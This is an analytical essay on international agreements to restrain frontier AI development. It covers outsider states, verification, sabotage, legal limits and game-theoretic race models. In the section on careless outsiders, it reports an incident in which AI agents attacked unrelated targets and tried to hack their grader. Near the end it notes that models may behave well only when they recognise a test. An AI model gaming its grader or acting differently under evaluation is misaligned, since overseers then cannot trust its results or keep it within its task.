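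A state can criminalize what its citizens do abroad, but its police can't arrest them there, so the threat works mainly on people who want to travel or go home. It could still matter a great deal, because so few people can run a frontier project. David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, said in 2025 that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge computing budget. The duties would be much harder to enforce against thousands of volunteers in an open collective. One of Plan A's authors, replying to a reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement, also warned that a ban on publishing would probably make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks.

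### What signatories can see, and how long they have

Satellites can detect large data centres by their buildings, substations and heat. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. A hundred H100s draw about 140 kilowatts, roughly as much as a supermarket. A project scattered over many homes has no single site to find, so investigators depend on sales records, informants and the group's appeals for members.

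*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check large AI projects. Three use hardware: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The others are whistleblowing, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. A holdout state could refuse the hardware and the interviews. Whistleblowing and intelligence work don't need its permission, but Baker and colleagues consider it unclear how effective either would be.

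Better verification technology would therefore mostly help members trust one another. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would require special hardware inside the data centres and a jointly trusted facility to run the checks, and an outsider would allow neither. Compliance with the ozone treaty was easier to check from outside because scientists can sample the air anywhere, whereas a training run leaves no comparable trace in the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China.

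The time that signatories spend noticing a project and agreeing what to do comes out of the time they have to stop it. What remains is the response window:

**response window = time the outsider needs − time to notice − time to decide**

The table assumes that signatories take two months to recognise what a new project is for and one month to decide. China's project would be public from the start.

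| Outsider's project | Time needed | Time to notice | Time to decide | Response window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holdout builds a new site, then trains for 100 days | 7.5 months | 2 months | 1 month | 4.5 months |
| Holdout puts chips in an existing data centre and trains for 100 days | 3.3 months | 2 months | 1 month | About 10 days |
| China catches up in the open | 6–12 months | None | 1 month | 5–11 months |
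| Individual with 1,000 chips, once training starts | 11 months | Unknown, perhaps never | 1 month | 10 months at most, perhaps none |

The draft sets short deadlines for disputes between members. A member must acknowledge a concern within 36 hours, explain itself within five days, and admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Executive Council calling for them. A non-member can ignore the concern. The Council also needs unanimity, so a disagreement between the United States and China could easily take more than a month.

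Most mild measures work too slowly to stop an outsider in the time available. An export ban doesn't affect chips that have already arrived, and sanctions have rarely ended nuclear programmes, even over many years. Signatories would need to have such measures in force before an outsider started, and to agree in advance how to respond if one started anyway.

### Sabotage and force

Article XII of the draft lists the harsher options. Members should first try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council, unless there is no time. They may then sabotage a project through cyber operations, seize its chips, or destroy its hardware by military means. Scher and colleagues call these protective actions and allow them against both members and non-members. A state that acts must publish its reasons, name its targets and say what would make it stop. It may not annex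 territory or try to change the regime.

Any member may act alone if the evidence is credible, and the Executive Council reviews the action only afterwards. This saves time when there are only ten days to act, but nobody can undo a mistaken strike.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed deterrence by sabotage in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. They expect that if any state tries to gain sole control of advanced AI, its rivals will sabotage the attempt preventively, with anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. It needs no treaty, but to keep it stable they recommend that states announce how they would escalate and build data centres far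 from cities. The draft doesn't ask for remote sites, partly because Scher and colleagues think an attacker could probably shut a data centre down without much harm to people nearby.

Threats of this kind would work best against a middle power with one large site and no nuclear weapons. Carrying them out against China or Russia would be dangerous, and an open collective has no single building to attack. Arnold (2025) argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that deterrence through sabotage is harder than its proponents acknowledge. An attack would be hard to time, because a government can see a data centre from space without knowing whether the developers inside are a month or three years from a dangerous result. It might attack far too early, or wait until they had copied the model to another country.

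Critics fear that a strike on a data centre could start a war. Scher and colleagues reply that states would use force against dangerous AI even without a treaty, and that written rules make the deterrent clearer and let the treaty limit the use of force. Members would also promise not to retaliate for a measured action, but that promise wouldn't bind the country under attack or its allies outside the agreement. The threat of force would be most credible if the United States and China both supported it, because few states could then count on a powerful protector.

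### What international law allows

Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties bars a treaty from imposing duties on a state without its consent. The United States never ratified the convention but accepts much of it as customary law. So an outsider would not break the agreement by training a model above the agreed ceiling. Members could still refuse to sell it chips, deny visas to its officials and prosecute their own citizens for helping it. If members banned the outsider's AI services, it might challenge the ban at the World Trade Organization, and they would probably invoke the exception for essential security interests.

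The UN Security Council can bind every state. In 2004, soon after the exposure of Abdul Qadeer Khan's network, it passed Resolution 1540, which requires all countries to outlaw attempts by non-state actors to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must also control exports of related materials. A similar resolution on AI could oblige countries outside the agreement to act against collectives, wealthy individuals and violent groups on their soil. But Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as one that doesn't act under the lawful authority of any state. An AI resolution with the same definition would not cover a relocated laboratory licensed by its host country.

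The Council can also act against a state directly. In October 2006, it imposed sanctions on North Korea through Resolution 1718, five days after the country's nuclear test, even though North Korea had announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Scher and colleagues cite this as a precedent for measures against a state that leaves their agreement. A resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France, so the Council cannot act against an outsider that is one of those five or is protected by one of them.

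The UN Charter forbids force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. The draft relies on self-defence under Article 51 and argues that the speed and scale of the threat may justify striking first. Article 51 refers to an armed attack. Many lawyers extend it to an attack that is about to happen, but a data centre that might produce a dangerous system next year is a much weaker case. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and called it self-defence, the Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the strike.

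Members can't make such strikes lawful by agreeing among themselves that they are, because the UN Charter takes precedence over other treaties. Covert sabotage is also hard to justify. International law sometimes lets a state respond to another's violation with a measure that would otherwise be illegal, but an outsider that never signed the agreement may not have violated anything. A government that believed its people's survival was at stake might well act anyway, but it would have fewer allies than if the Security Council had passed a resolution supporting it.

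### Sovereignty and surveillance

Both leading proposals let the United States and China decide most of what other countries may build. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, objects that states with bargaining power would decide what is banned everywhere. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also gave a few states a privileged position, but almost every country joined because it offered them security and civilian technology. Weaker states have no say today over who builds superintelligence, but the draft gives them very little in return for their consent. They may recommend amendments, which the Executive Council can ignore.

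Signatories could make this easier to accept by copying the Montreal Protocol's rule for non-members that comply. A government that found it politically impossible to sign could admit inspectors and keep its supply of chips. Taiwan already does something similar. It isn't a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts international inspections of its nuclear plants through an arrangement with the United States.

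Inspections also create suspicion. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that governments would still have to trust the inspectors, the monitoring hardware and each other's willingness not to use visits for spying. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could expose secrets, hinder innovation and centralise power. They would limit verification to projects that use thousands of chips for months, and they suggest that several parties approve any enforcement action. The draft goes much further, covering clusters of 17 chips and letting officials interview researchers and track where they work.

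Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is more likely to lead to tyranny. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed orders, one to ten people might control it. This is a strong reply to anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but less convincing to people who doubt that or whose government would welcome another reason to watch its scientists. Limits on how officials may use the information would help in countries with independent courts, but probably not elsewhere.

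### Limits and exit rules that respond to outsiders

If an outsider publishes its discoveries, it can weaken the agreement inside member states too. Scher and colleagues point out that if methods improve threefold a year, inspectors have to monitor clusters a third as large each year to keep the same protection. The limit of 16 H100s would then fall below a single chip in about two and a half years, or in almost seven if methods improved 1.5-fold a year. The head of the inspectorate could lower the limits at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. Lowering the limits can preserve protection for a few years at most. After that, members would have to monitor ordinary computers, which the agreement's drafters think would be wrong even if it were possible.

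Members might also want to train more powerful models if an outsider were about to overtake them. Finke's four-month withdrawal notice is meant for this case and matches the fastest data-centre build so far. Finke assumes that members can't reliably predict how many chips an outsider will get. A member that gave notice on the day construction began could start training just as the outsider's site opened. With clusters of the same size, both would finish on the same day. A member with three times as many chips would need only about a month for its run, so it could give notice up to two months late and still finish in time. Four months is short for a treaty but not unusual, falling at the 28th percentile in a survey of 86 international agreements that Finke cites.

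The draft instead requires a departing state to spend its twelve months giving up its large clusters and chipmaking equipment or making them permanently unusable, so the state couldn't leave in order to race an outsider. Scher and colleagues want members to stop the outsider, by force if necessary, while Finke wants them to be able to stay ahead of it.

Governments that think any superintelligence would be fatal have little to gain from staying ahead, since that would only change who builds it. A short notice period for withdrawal makes more sense for governments that mainly fear domination by a rival, but it also makes it easier for a member to leave for selfish reasons and blame an outsider. Raising the limits for everyone at once would avoid that problem, and Finke's main recommendation takes this collective approach. After a fixed period, a new organisation would set the conditions for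 relaxing the limits, and members could withdraw only in response to extraordinary events. Under the draft, the United States and China would both have to agree to any increase in the limits.

### More audited chips or fewer chips

Plan A would let the world's computing power grow as long as auditors could see it. The hidden project in its scenario would have only 0.25% of the world's chips at the start of 2029. To try to make this growth reversible, the plan would have the new chips destroyed if the agreement broke down, for instance through kill switches that each side's rival controls, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

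The alternative, Plan S, would shut down AI development altogether. Some readers of the announcement wanted to go further and destroy many existing chips, the chip factories and the lithography machines. The AI Futures Project calls Plan S a serious proposal that might even be better than Plan A, but worries mainly that a shutdown would eventually collapse and the race would start again.

The two plans have opposite effects on an outsider's position. One of Plan A's authors argued that a secret project with 100,000 chips would gain little strategic advantage in a world full of audited chips, but might gain a lot in a world with hardly any. A commenter replied that such a project would still have to build robots, factories and weapons before it could dominate anyone, and that others would notice this work. This reply is wrong if a superintelligence could do decisive harm without a visible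 industrial build-up.

The choice therefore depends on whether signatories fear that an outsider will overpower them or that it will lose control of a superintelligence. An outsider needs more computing power than the signatories have to overpower them, so growth under audit protects them. The danger of an outsider losing control depends only on the absolute number of chips it has, and Scher and colleagues judge the danger from unmonitored chips in the same way. By that measure, growth under Plan A could increase the danger, because more chips could go missing.

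Growth also makes the consequences worse if the agreement fails. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the plan, includes the argument that a race after a collapse would be much faster and more dangerous than a race would have been if nobody had tried Plan A. The kill switches are supposed to prevent this, but Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that even a few days' delay in destroying a defector's chips could be fatal. The defector might have secretly disabled the switches or copied its models elsewhere before the attack. Friedman adds that, by the project's own assessment, many of the verification systems Plan A needs don't exist yet.

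Shrinking the chip supply also has a weakness, because signatories can destroy only the chips they control. If the United States, China and their allies scrapped nine-tenths of their 18.2 million H100-equivalents, they would have about 1.8 million left, as many as the outsiders. Scher and colleagues think that a country without chips or a chip industry might need a decade or more to build what it needed for superintelligence. Their draft agreement still keeps chips and the chip industry for safe uses, and lets the Executive Council limit yearly production to what is needed for replacement and modest growth.

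Reducing signatories' chip stocks slowly seems safer than reducing them suddenly. An outsider under embargo would lose chips to wear every year, and signatories could let their own stocks shrink at the same rate. They would keep their advantage as long as the embargo held and AI methods didn't improve faster than the chips wore out.

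## Judge whether restraint still pays for the signatories

A government that holds back its own AI developers is betting that nobody outside the agreement will take their place. Opponents of restraint argue that an outsider will build dangerous AI anyway, and less carefully than the signatories would have. They say restraint won't delay outsiders, so the signatories shouldn't restrain themselves.

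Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion depends on a fourth, that by racing we would build the AI first, keep control of it, and use it to stop everyone else. If the outsider carried on anyway, our racing would only add a second dangerous project.

### Would an outsider build it, and less carefully?

How much the claim that someone will build dangerous AI anyway weighs against restraint depends on how soon they could do it. China could probably automate AI research within a year of a freeze, so if it stays outside the agreement, the claim is almost certainly true. If China joins, the next candidate would need one to three years to reach that level, and possibly many more to go beyond it without new chips. The value of that delay depends on how signatories use it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that even an extra year or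 two of work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to act as their developers intend, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. If he is right, three years of restraint would be useful even if an outsider built dangerous AI in the fourth.

Outsiders would probably be less careful on average, because governments that take the danger seriously are more likely to sign. MIRI raises this objection to its own proposal, noting that when only some countries join, the most responsible developers slow down while the reckless ones race ahead. But an outsider should be compared with a signatory that has dropped restraint and is racing too, and racing developers have accidents. Amodei describes a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that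 was grading them. Nobody was hurt, and he says milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. An outsider with no close competitor might have more time for safety work than a signatory in a tight race.

### Does restraint slow outsiders down?

The premise that a country's restraint delays nobody is true for most countries. If the Netherlands stopped training large models, that would not delay anyone elsewhere by even a day. The premise is mostly false for the United States, because followers copy the leader. In Gan's main example, the leader can stop for twelve months before the follower catches up.

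A leader can also slow down a great deal without losing its lead. In Gan's model, a leader going at full speed puts half of its computing power into research. It could cut that share to 0.85 percent and still be the first to build AI that outperforms the best scientists, after 47 months instead of 18. At 0.5 percent, the follower would overtake it after about 20 months. Cutting to 0.85 percent would be reckless, since the follower would be right behind at the most dangerous stage, but the leader could stay well above that share and still go much slower than full speed.

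Gan also estimates the chance that either country causes a catastrophe. It is 80 percent if both race, 29 percent if the leader alone pauses for twelve months and spends the time on safety research, and 27 percent if both pause for twelve months. So for the first year, the leader gets nearly all the benefit of a joint pause without the follower's cooperation. After that it needs an agreement, because a leader that paused alone for 24 months would be overtaken. A joint pause of that length lowers the risk to 7 percent.

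These percentages rest on two strong assumptions. The first is that the leader's own development at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, a judgement Gan takes from the AI Futures Project. The second, which is the unstated fourth premise again, is that whichever country finishes first ends the danger from the other, for example through a defensive intervention. If both countries' projects run to completion instead, the risk is 99 percent with a race, 94 percent if the leader pauses alone for a year, and 79 percent if both pause for two years. Much of the benefit of pausing alone therefore depends on the second assumption.

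Some domestic limits on AI development make the world less safe while a follower races. Gan tests a risk ceiling, which slows development just enough to keep the chance of catastrophe each month below a set level, and a delay rule, which limits researchers to models from some months earlier. For the leader alone, the ceiling cuts the risk from 75 percent to 65 percent, and the delay rule cuts it to 68 percent. With a follower racing, the ceiling raises the global risk from 80 percent to 97 percent, and the delay rule raises it to 87 percent.

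Both rules slow the leader mainly near the end, when its models are most capable. That gives the follower time to catch up, so two dangerous projects run at once. Holding research to 5 percent of computing power throughout, with 25 percent for safety, works much better and cuts the global risk to 41 percent. Signatories that expect determined outsiders should therefore slow down early and steadily. Plan A schedules its pause late, when AI is about as capable as the best human experts, so it depends more on keeping outsiders far behind.

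### An illustrative comparison

Simple arithmetic shows which disagreements matter. Count a catastrophe as a loss of 1 and domination by another power as a loss of 0.5. Suppose a race carries a 0.4 chance of catastrophe and otherwise an even chance that another power comes to dominate. The expected loss from racing is then

**0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.55**

Suppose restraint carries a 0.05 chance of catastrophe by itself, perhaps because a member cheats. If that doesn't happen, there is a chance q that an outsider builds dangerous AI. This ends in catastrophe in 60 percent of cases and in domination in the rest, for an average loss of 0.8. The expected loss from restraint is

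**0.05 + 0.95 × 0.8 × q**

Restraint has the lower expected loss as long as q is below about 0.66, so signatories could be right to hold back even if they think an outsider is more likely than not to succeed. The inputs are illustrative, so the table shows results for other values.

| Change to the inputs | Loss from racing | Restraint wins while q is below |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| A race carries a 10% chance of catastrophe | 0.33 | 0.36 |
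| A race carries a 15% chance | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| A race carries a 60% chance, the same as the outsider's project | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| A race carries a 75% chance | 0.81 | 1, so always |
| Domination is as bad as catastrophe | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Domination counts for only 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| A racing signatory has only a 10% chance of being dominated | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| The same, and a race carries a 10% chance of catastrophe | 0.15 | 0.13 |
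| An outsider's success always ends in catastrophe | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Restraint also costs 0.1 in delayed benefits | 0.55 | 0.53 |

The danger of the race matters most, followed by the signatory's confidence that it would win. How bad domination would be matters little, though much of the public debate is about it, because a country can also be dominated after losing a race. The severity of domination matters more to a government that is nearly sure of winning. If that government has only a 10 percent chance of being dominated after a race, the limit on q is 0.43 when domination is as bad as catastrophe and 0.59 when it is a tenth as bad.

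*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) treats this as a separate variable, the winner's advantage, which runs from 0 (no advantage) to 1 (winner-takes-all). It assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. At that risk, with the other inputs unchanged, restraint is the better choice if q is below 0.41.

The value of q also grows with time. If outsiders have a 10 percent chance of succeeding each year, q passes 0.66 after about ten years, which is how long Plan A would delay superintelligence. At 20 percent a year, it takes less than five. For q to stay below 0.66 through a thirty-year halt, which the MIRI draft allows for, the yearly chance would have to be below about 3.5 percent. The comparison also assumes that restraint ends well if no outsider succeeds. If it ended in the same race ten years later, signatories would have gained only the delay and whatever safety research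 they had done.

### Who disagrees about which number

MIRI expects superintelligence built with present methods to be fatal whoever builds it. That puts the danger of a race close to 1, so restraint is better than racing however likely an outsider is to succeed, and the right response to outsiders is to stop them. MIRI still thinks that a halt by the leading country alone would most likely fail, because the country in second place would catch up and carry on. It also warns that members who have their own chips and doubt that they can stop an outsider may abandon the agreement and join the race. Joining would gain them nothing if MIRI is right about the danger, so the warning makes sense only because many governments don't share its view.

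Amodei is the clearest example of someone who rejects it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. He believes that developers can build AI safely, that its benefits are great, and that authoritarian states must not build it first. If he is right, a race is less dangerous and restraint gives up more, so a smaller chance that an outsider will build dangerous AI is enough to make restraint not worthwhile. He still wants companies to slow down because he thinks the risk depends on how fast and how carefully they work.

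The AI Futures Project thinks racing is about as dangerous as the 75 percent row assumes, but is more optimistic about holding others back. In its scenario, it puts the chance that a covert project stays hidden and moves fast enough to win at less than 10 percent, and concludes that a government would not think one worth trying. A reader objected that China might sign and cheat just to slow America down, in which case the covert project wouldn't have to win. That motive is plausible, but China would have to slow its own open development by as much. An outsider could gain from the signatories' restraint without slowing down at all.

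The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that China would want Plan A. China leads in batteries, power plants, industrial robots and much else, and may not believe that it would lose its independence by lagging eight months in AI. The plan would also let each country cripple the other's economy, but doesn't settle how they should resolve disputes before resorting to that. An AI Futures Project author replied that whichever side is falling behind has more reason to want a deal, so the United States would become keener if China were catching up. The reply seems right for two close rivals. But a third country that is far behind both has less to fear from a race it can't influence, and may prefer to wait and copy the winner.

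*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from the assumptions of those who want to race. It argues that if superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, rivals have strong reason to attack the project before it finishes. It also argues that losing control of such a system would be fatal for the country that built it, and that even a controlled system would give a handful of people enough power to end democracy at home. Rational governments that understood these dangers would race only if they expected others to race. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, unlike a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

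They illustrate it with payoffs of 10 each if both states hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, their table gives 2 to the state that held back and 0 to the one that raced. This must be a slip, because holding back would then always be best and trust would not matter. With those two entries swapped, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will is more than one in nine. This is why they think imperfect inspections would be enough. But if mutual restraint were worth only 3, each state would need to be at least 50 percent sure that the other would hold back.

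Outsiders make that confidence harder to reach, because every state that could build the system has to hold back. If ten states could build it, and each had an independent 95 percent chance of holding back, the chance of all ten holding back would be only about 60 percent. Katzke and Futerman also admit that agreements would become harder to verify if developers could spread training over many sites or train with much less hardware.

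Their own example shows how a government could recognize the danger and still race. In it, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If the United States considers Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control of its own, it will build, because that carries the smaller risk. To change that choice, an agreement would have to bring the chance that anyone else builds superintelligence below 10 percent. This limit is far stricter than 66 percent because the example puts the danger of racing at only 10 percent and assumes that the United States would certainly win.

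Katzke and Futerman are least convincing when they expect that enforcement would hardly be necessary once leaders understood the danger. They may be right about Washington and Beijing, but the outsiders that matter most are those whose leaders have heard the warnings and don't believe them.

### What the race models add

More racers usually mean more danger. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams that can each gain speed by cutting safety. The team with the highest score for skill minus safety finishes first, and the less safety it kept, the more likely it is to cause a disaster. If no team knows how skilled anyone is, itself included, the chance of disaster is

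**1 − µ ÷ (e × n)**

or zero if that comes out negative. Here n is the number of teams, and µ measures how much skill counts compared with risk-taking. The enmity e is how bad each team considers a rival's success, from 0 for indifference to 1 for as bad as a disaster.

If e = 0.5, the value given to domination above, and µ = 1, the chance of disaster with five teams is 60 percent. If two of them sign an agreement and stop, it falls to 33 percent, because each of the three still racing has fewer rivals to beat. This counters the claim that partial restraint achieves nothing. The effect would be weaker if the two that stopped were the most careful, but the model doesn't cover that case because it assumes that all teams start with the same attitude to safety. If each team knows only its own skill, and skill counts for much more than risk-taking, extra teams instead make disaster less likely,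 because the winner will probably be skilled enough not to need shortcuts.

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams that know more about one another's skill take more risks than teams that know nothing. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find instead that hidden progress makes mutual restraint harder to keep up. Their two firms can slow down, stop and restart at any time, and each reacts to what the other does, so a firm that can hide its progress for a while can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong's teams choose their level of safety once and cannot stop together, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is closer to a restraint agreement and gives better support for openness. According to Gan, a 2024 paper by Emery-Xu and colleagues mainly examines how uncertainty about rivals' capabilities and the decisiveness of the race affect the risk.

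In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible once the more capable firm's AI gets ahead of that research. Both firms race when the risk is low, but only restraint can last as an equilibrium when it is high. At intermediate risk, either can happen, so much depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Faster safety research and more patient firms both favour restraint.

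In this model, the follower keeps racing while the leader stops at a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle and waits for either that research or its rival to catch up. Signatories could similarly tolerate an outsider that is still well below the danger level. But this works only if the follower also slows down when it catches up, which it will do only if it fears the disaster too. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high risk of disaster likewise prefer to stop if and only if their rivals stop, and when they can't see clearly whether a rival has stopped, they fall into a war of attrition. An outsider that considers the risk small will keep going, as firms do in the low-risk case.

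### How long two rivals would keep an agreement

There is no world government to force states to keep their promises, so a treaty has to make keeping them worthwhile. The economist Scott Barrett argued in 2003 that environmental treaties succeed when their own terms make countries want to join and comply. Economists call such treaties self-enforcing. Gan cites Barrett's work and asks whether an AI pause between two rivals could be self-enforcing.

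In his game, each country can pause or secretly advance. He sets the payoffs at 2.5 for each country if both pause and 1.0 if both advance. A country that advances without being caught receives 3.2, and one that pauses while the other advances receives 0.6. Without inspections, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and both countries advance.

Under inspections, a country that cheats gets 3.2 if it isn't caught in time, but only 1.0, the payoff from racing, if it is. Once the chance of being caught in time reaches 32 percent, cheating is worth no more on average than the 2.5 from complying. The shorter the response window, the harder inspectors must look to reach 32 percent, and the more monitoring costs. Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, so neither will pay more than that for monitoring. At Gan's assumed price, deterrence costs 1.5 when the response window is 6.9 months.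 With a shorter window, at least one country would rather race than pay for monitoring.

The follower's window starts at 12 months, but it shrinks because both countries keep adding chips during the pause. It reaches 6.9 months in month 18.9, the last date at which cooperation holds. Other terms move the date:

| Terms of the agreement | Cooperation holds until |
|---|---|
| Gan's main example | Month 18.9 |
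| Both countries do the same safety research, with verification | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| A country needs two months to restart development after an alarm | Month 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | Month 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never starts |

Gan chose the outcome values and monitoring cost for illustration, so the mechanism is more believable than the dates, which are not forecasts of how long a treaty would last. By this reasoning, Plan A's five-year pause would need much cheaper monitoring, a limit on new chips or much larger gains from cooperation. The agreement also gets harder to keep as the two countries become more evenly matched. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader and is six months behind, cooperation can't start at Gan's main monitoring cost, but it can at half that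 cost.

A 32 percent chance of detection should deter a calculating government, but one that tried anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time, which would not reassure anyone who thinks a single success would be fatal. Cutting that success rate to 10 percent at the start of the pause would take six times as much monitoring, and each country would have to pay more than three times what it gains from cooperating.

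The threat to start racing again also has to be credible. When Gan replaces the milder risks in his game with the 80 percent risk from his simulated race, a country that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than race, and the rival would know it. Racing becomes survivable enough for the threat to work only after six months of safety research, and cooperation then holds from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Governments that share MIRI's view can't credibly threaten to race, so they would have to threaten something else, such as sabotage.

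### How an outsider could break the bargain

Gan's game has only two players, and both accept inspections. An outsider hasn't agreed to any terms, so the 32 percent rule doesn't apply to it, and a threat to end the pause may mean little to a country that never expected a pause. But the shrinking window still applies to any outsider whose stock of chips is growing, which strengthens the case for cutting off its chip supply.

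Outsiders also affect the bargain between the members. Gan's value of 2.5 for mutual restraint includes a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. If outsiders raise that chance to 15 percent and the other outcomes keep their values, the value of mutual restraint falls to 2.35, the members need a window of 9.8 months, and cooperation lasts only until about month 8. At a little over 18 percent, cooperation can't start at all. An outsider could therefore break up an agreement between two much stronger countries without catching up with them, by making their restraint look less worthwhile.

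Conversely, each percentage point that members cut from the risk under cooperation adds about two months to Gan's date, so they have a selfish reason to share the cost of containing outsiders. But the calculation probably exaggerates how much an outsider weakens the case for restraint, because a country that left the agreement to race would face that outsider too.

### Laboratories that wait for their rivals

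AI companies face the same problem and often make their restraint depend on what others do. Anthropic has committed unilaterally to giving outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. But in his September essay, Amodei left limits on the speed of development to coordination among companies in democratic countries, with help from their governments, and then to talks with authoritarian ones. In November he proposed a law that would include a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and said Anthropic had taken first steps towards following it voluntarily. He wants the United States to talk to China about safety while keeping its export controls. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI can't be built safely, a promise that does not depend on what rivals do.

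*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably to the first essay, and *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants to pace development. At the end of September, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Days later, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (The Star, 2026) reported that the president had turned down the kind of cooperation that Amodei's third step requires.

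Critics attack the plan from opposite sides. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thinks it gives up too much. Karpf thinks it leaves too much power with the companies, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that kept every company in its present place would benefit the leader. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks the danger of a Chinese lead has been asserted more than demonstrated. He asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination.

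Katzke and Futerman point out that if one side credibly promises to hold back as long as its rival does, that can be enough to persuade the rival to promise the same. But the promise has to say which rivals count. If any developer anywhere can release everyone else from their promises, the promises are nearly worthless, because there will always be one who refuses. A better version would count only developers who are within, say, six months of the frontier and still gaining. A company would then stay bound if a small laboratory abroad announced a large training run, but not if a serious competitor overtook it.

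### When to continue, tighten, loosen or leave

Governments should agree, before an outsider appears, on exactly which signs to watch for, because a government that already wants to race will find some rumour to justify racing.

| What a signatory can observe | What it should do |
|---|---|
| The nearest outsider needs longer to catch up than members need to notice, decide and stop it | Continue |
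| Outside chip stocks are growing, a large new site is going up, or retrained public models are getting close to the danger level on private tests | Tighten chip controls, lower the training limits and protect model files better |
| Members' best models pass safety tests that the members set in advance, and inspectors can still account for the chips | Loosen the limits for all members together |
| An outsider is months from the danger level, efforts to stop it have failed, and the member has good evidence that it could get there first and keep control | Leave, if the other members won't raise the limits together |
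| An outsider is just as close, but no member could control what it built | Stay, and put everything into stopping the outsider |

Signatories may be right to loosen their restraint even if outsiders are no closer to building dangerous AI. If safety research cuts the danger of unrestricted development from 0.4 to 0.1, the maximum chance of outsider success that still justifies restraint falls from 0.66 to 0.36. A signatory that puts that chance at 0.5 would be right to hold back before the research and to loosen after it. Signatories would need evidence that the research had worked, and good test results would not provide it if models behave well only when they recognise a test.

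Certainty that an outsider will succeed is not enough reason to leave the agreement. In the comparison, that certainty raises the loss from restraint to 0.81, against 0.55 for racing, but racing remains the better choice only while its own risk of catastrophe is below about 75 percent. A government that leaves in a panic, with a few months to overtake a rival, is likely to run a more dangerous project than it had in mind when it signed. Its departure would also give every other member one more outsider to fear.

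A member should therefore want two independent kinds of evidence before it leaves the agreement, such as a confirmed count of the outsider's chips and results from private tests of its models. A single intelligence report or a company's boast would justify a closer look and perhaps tighter controls. Members can undo tighter controls if the evidence turns out to be wrong, but would find it much harder to stop a race once it had started.
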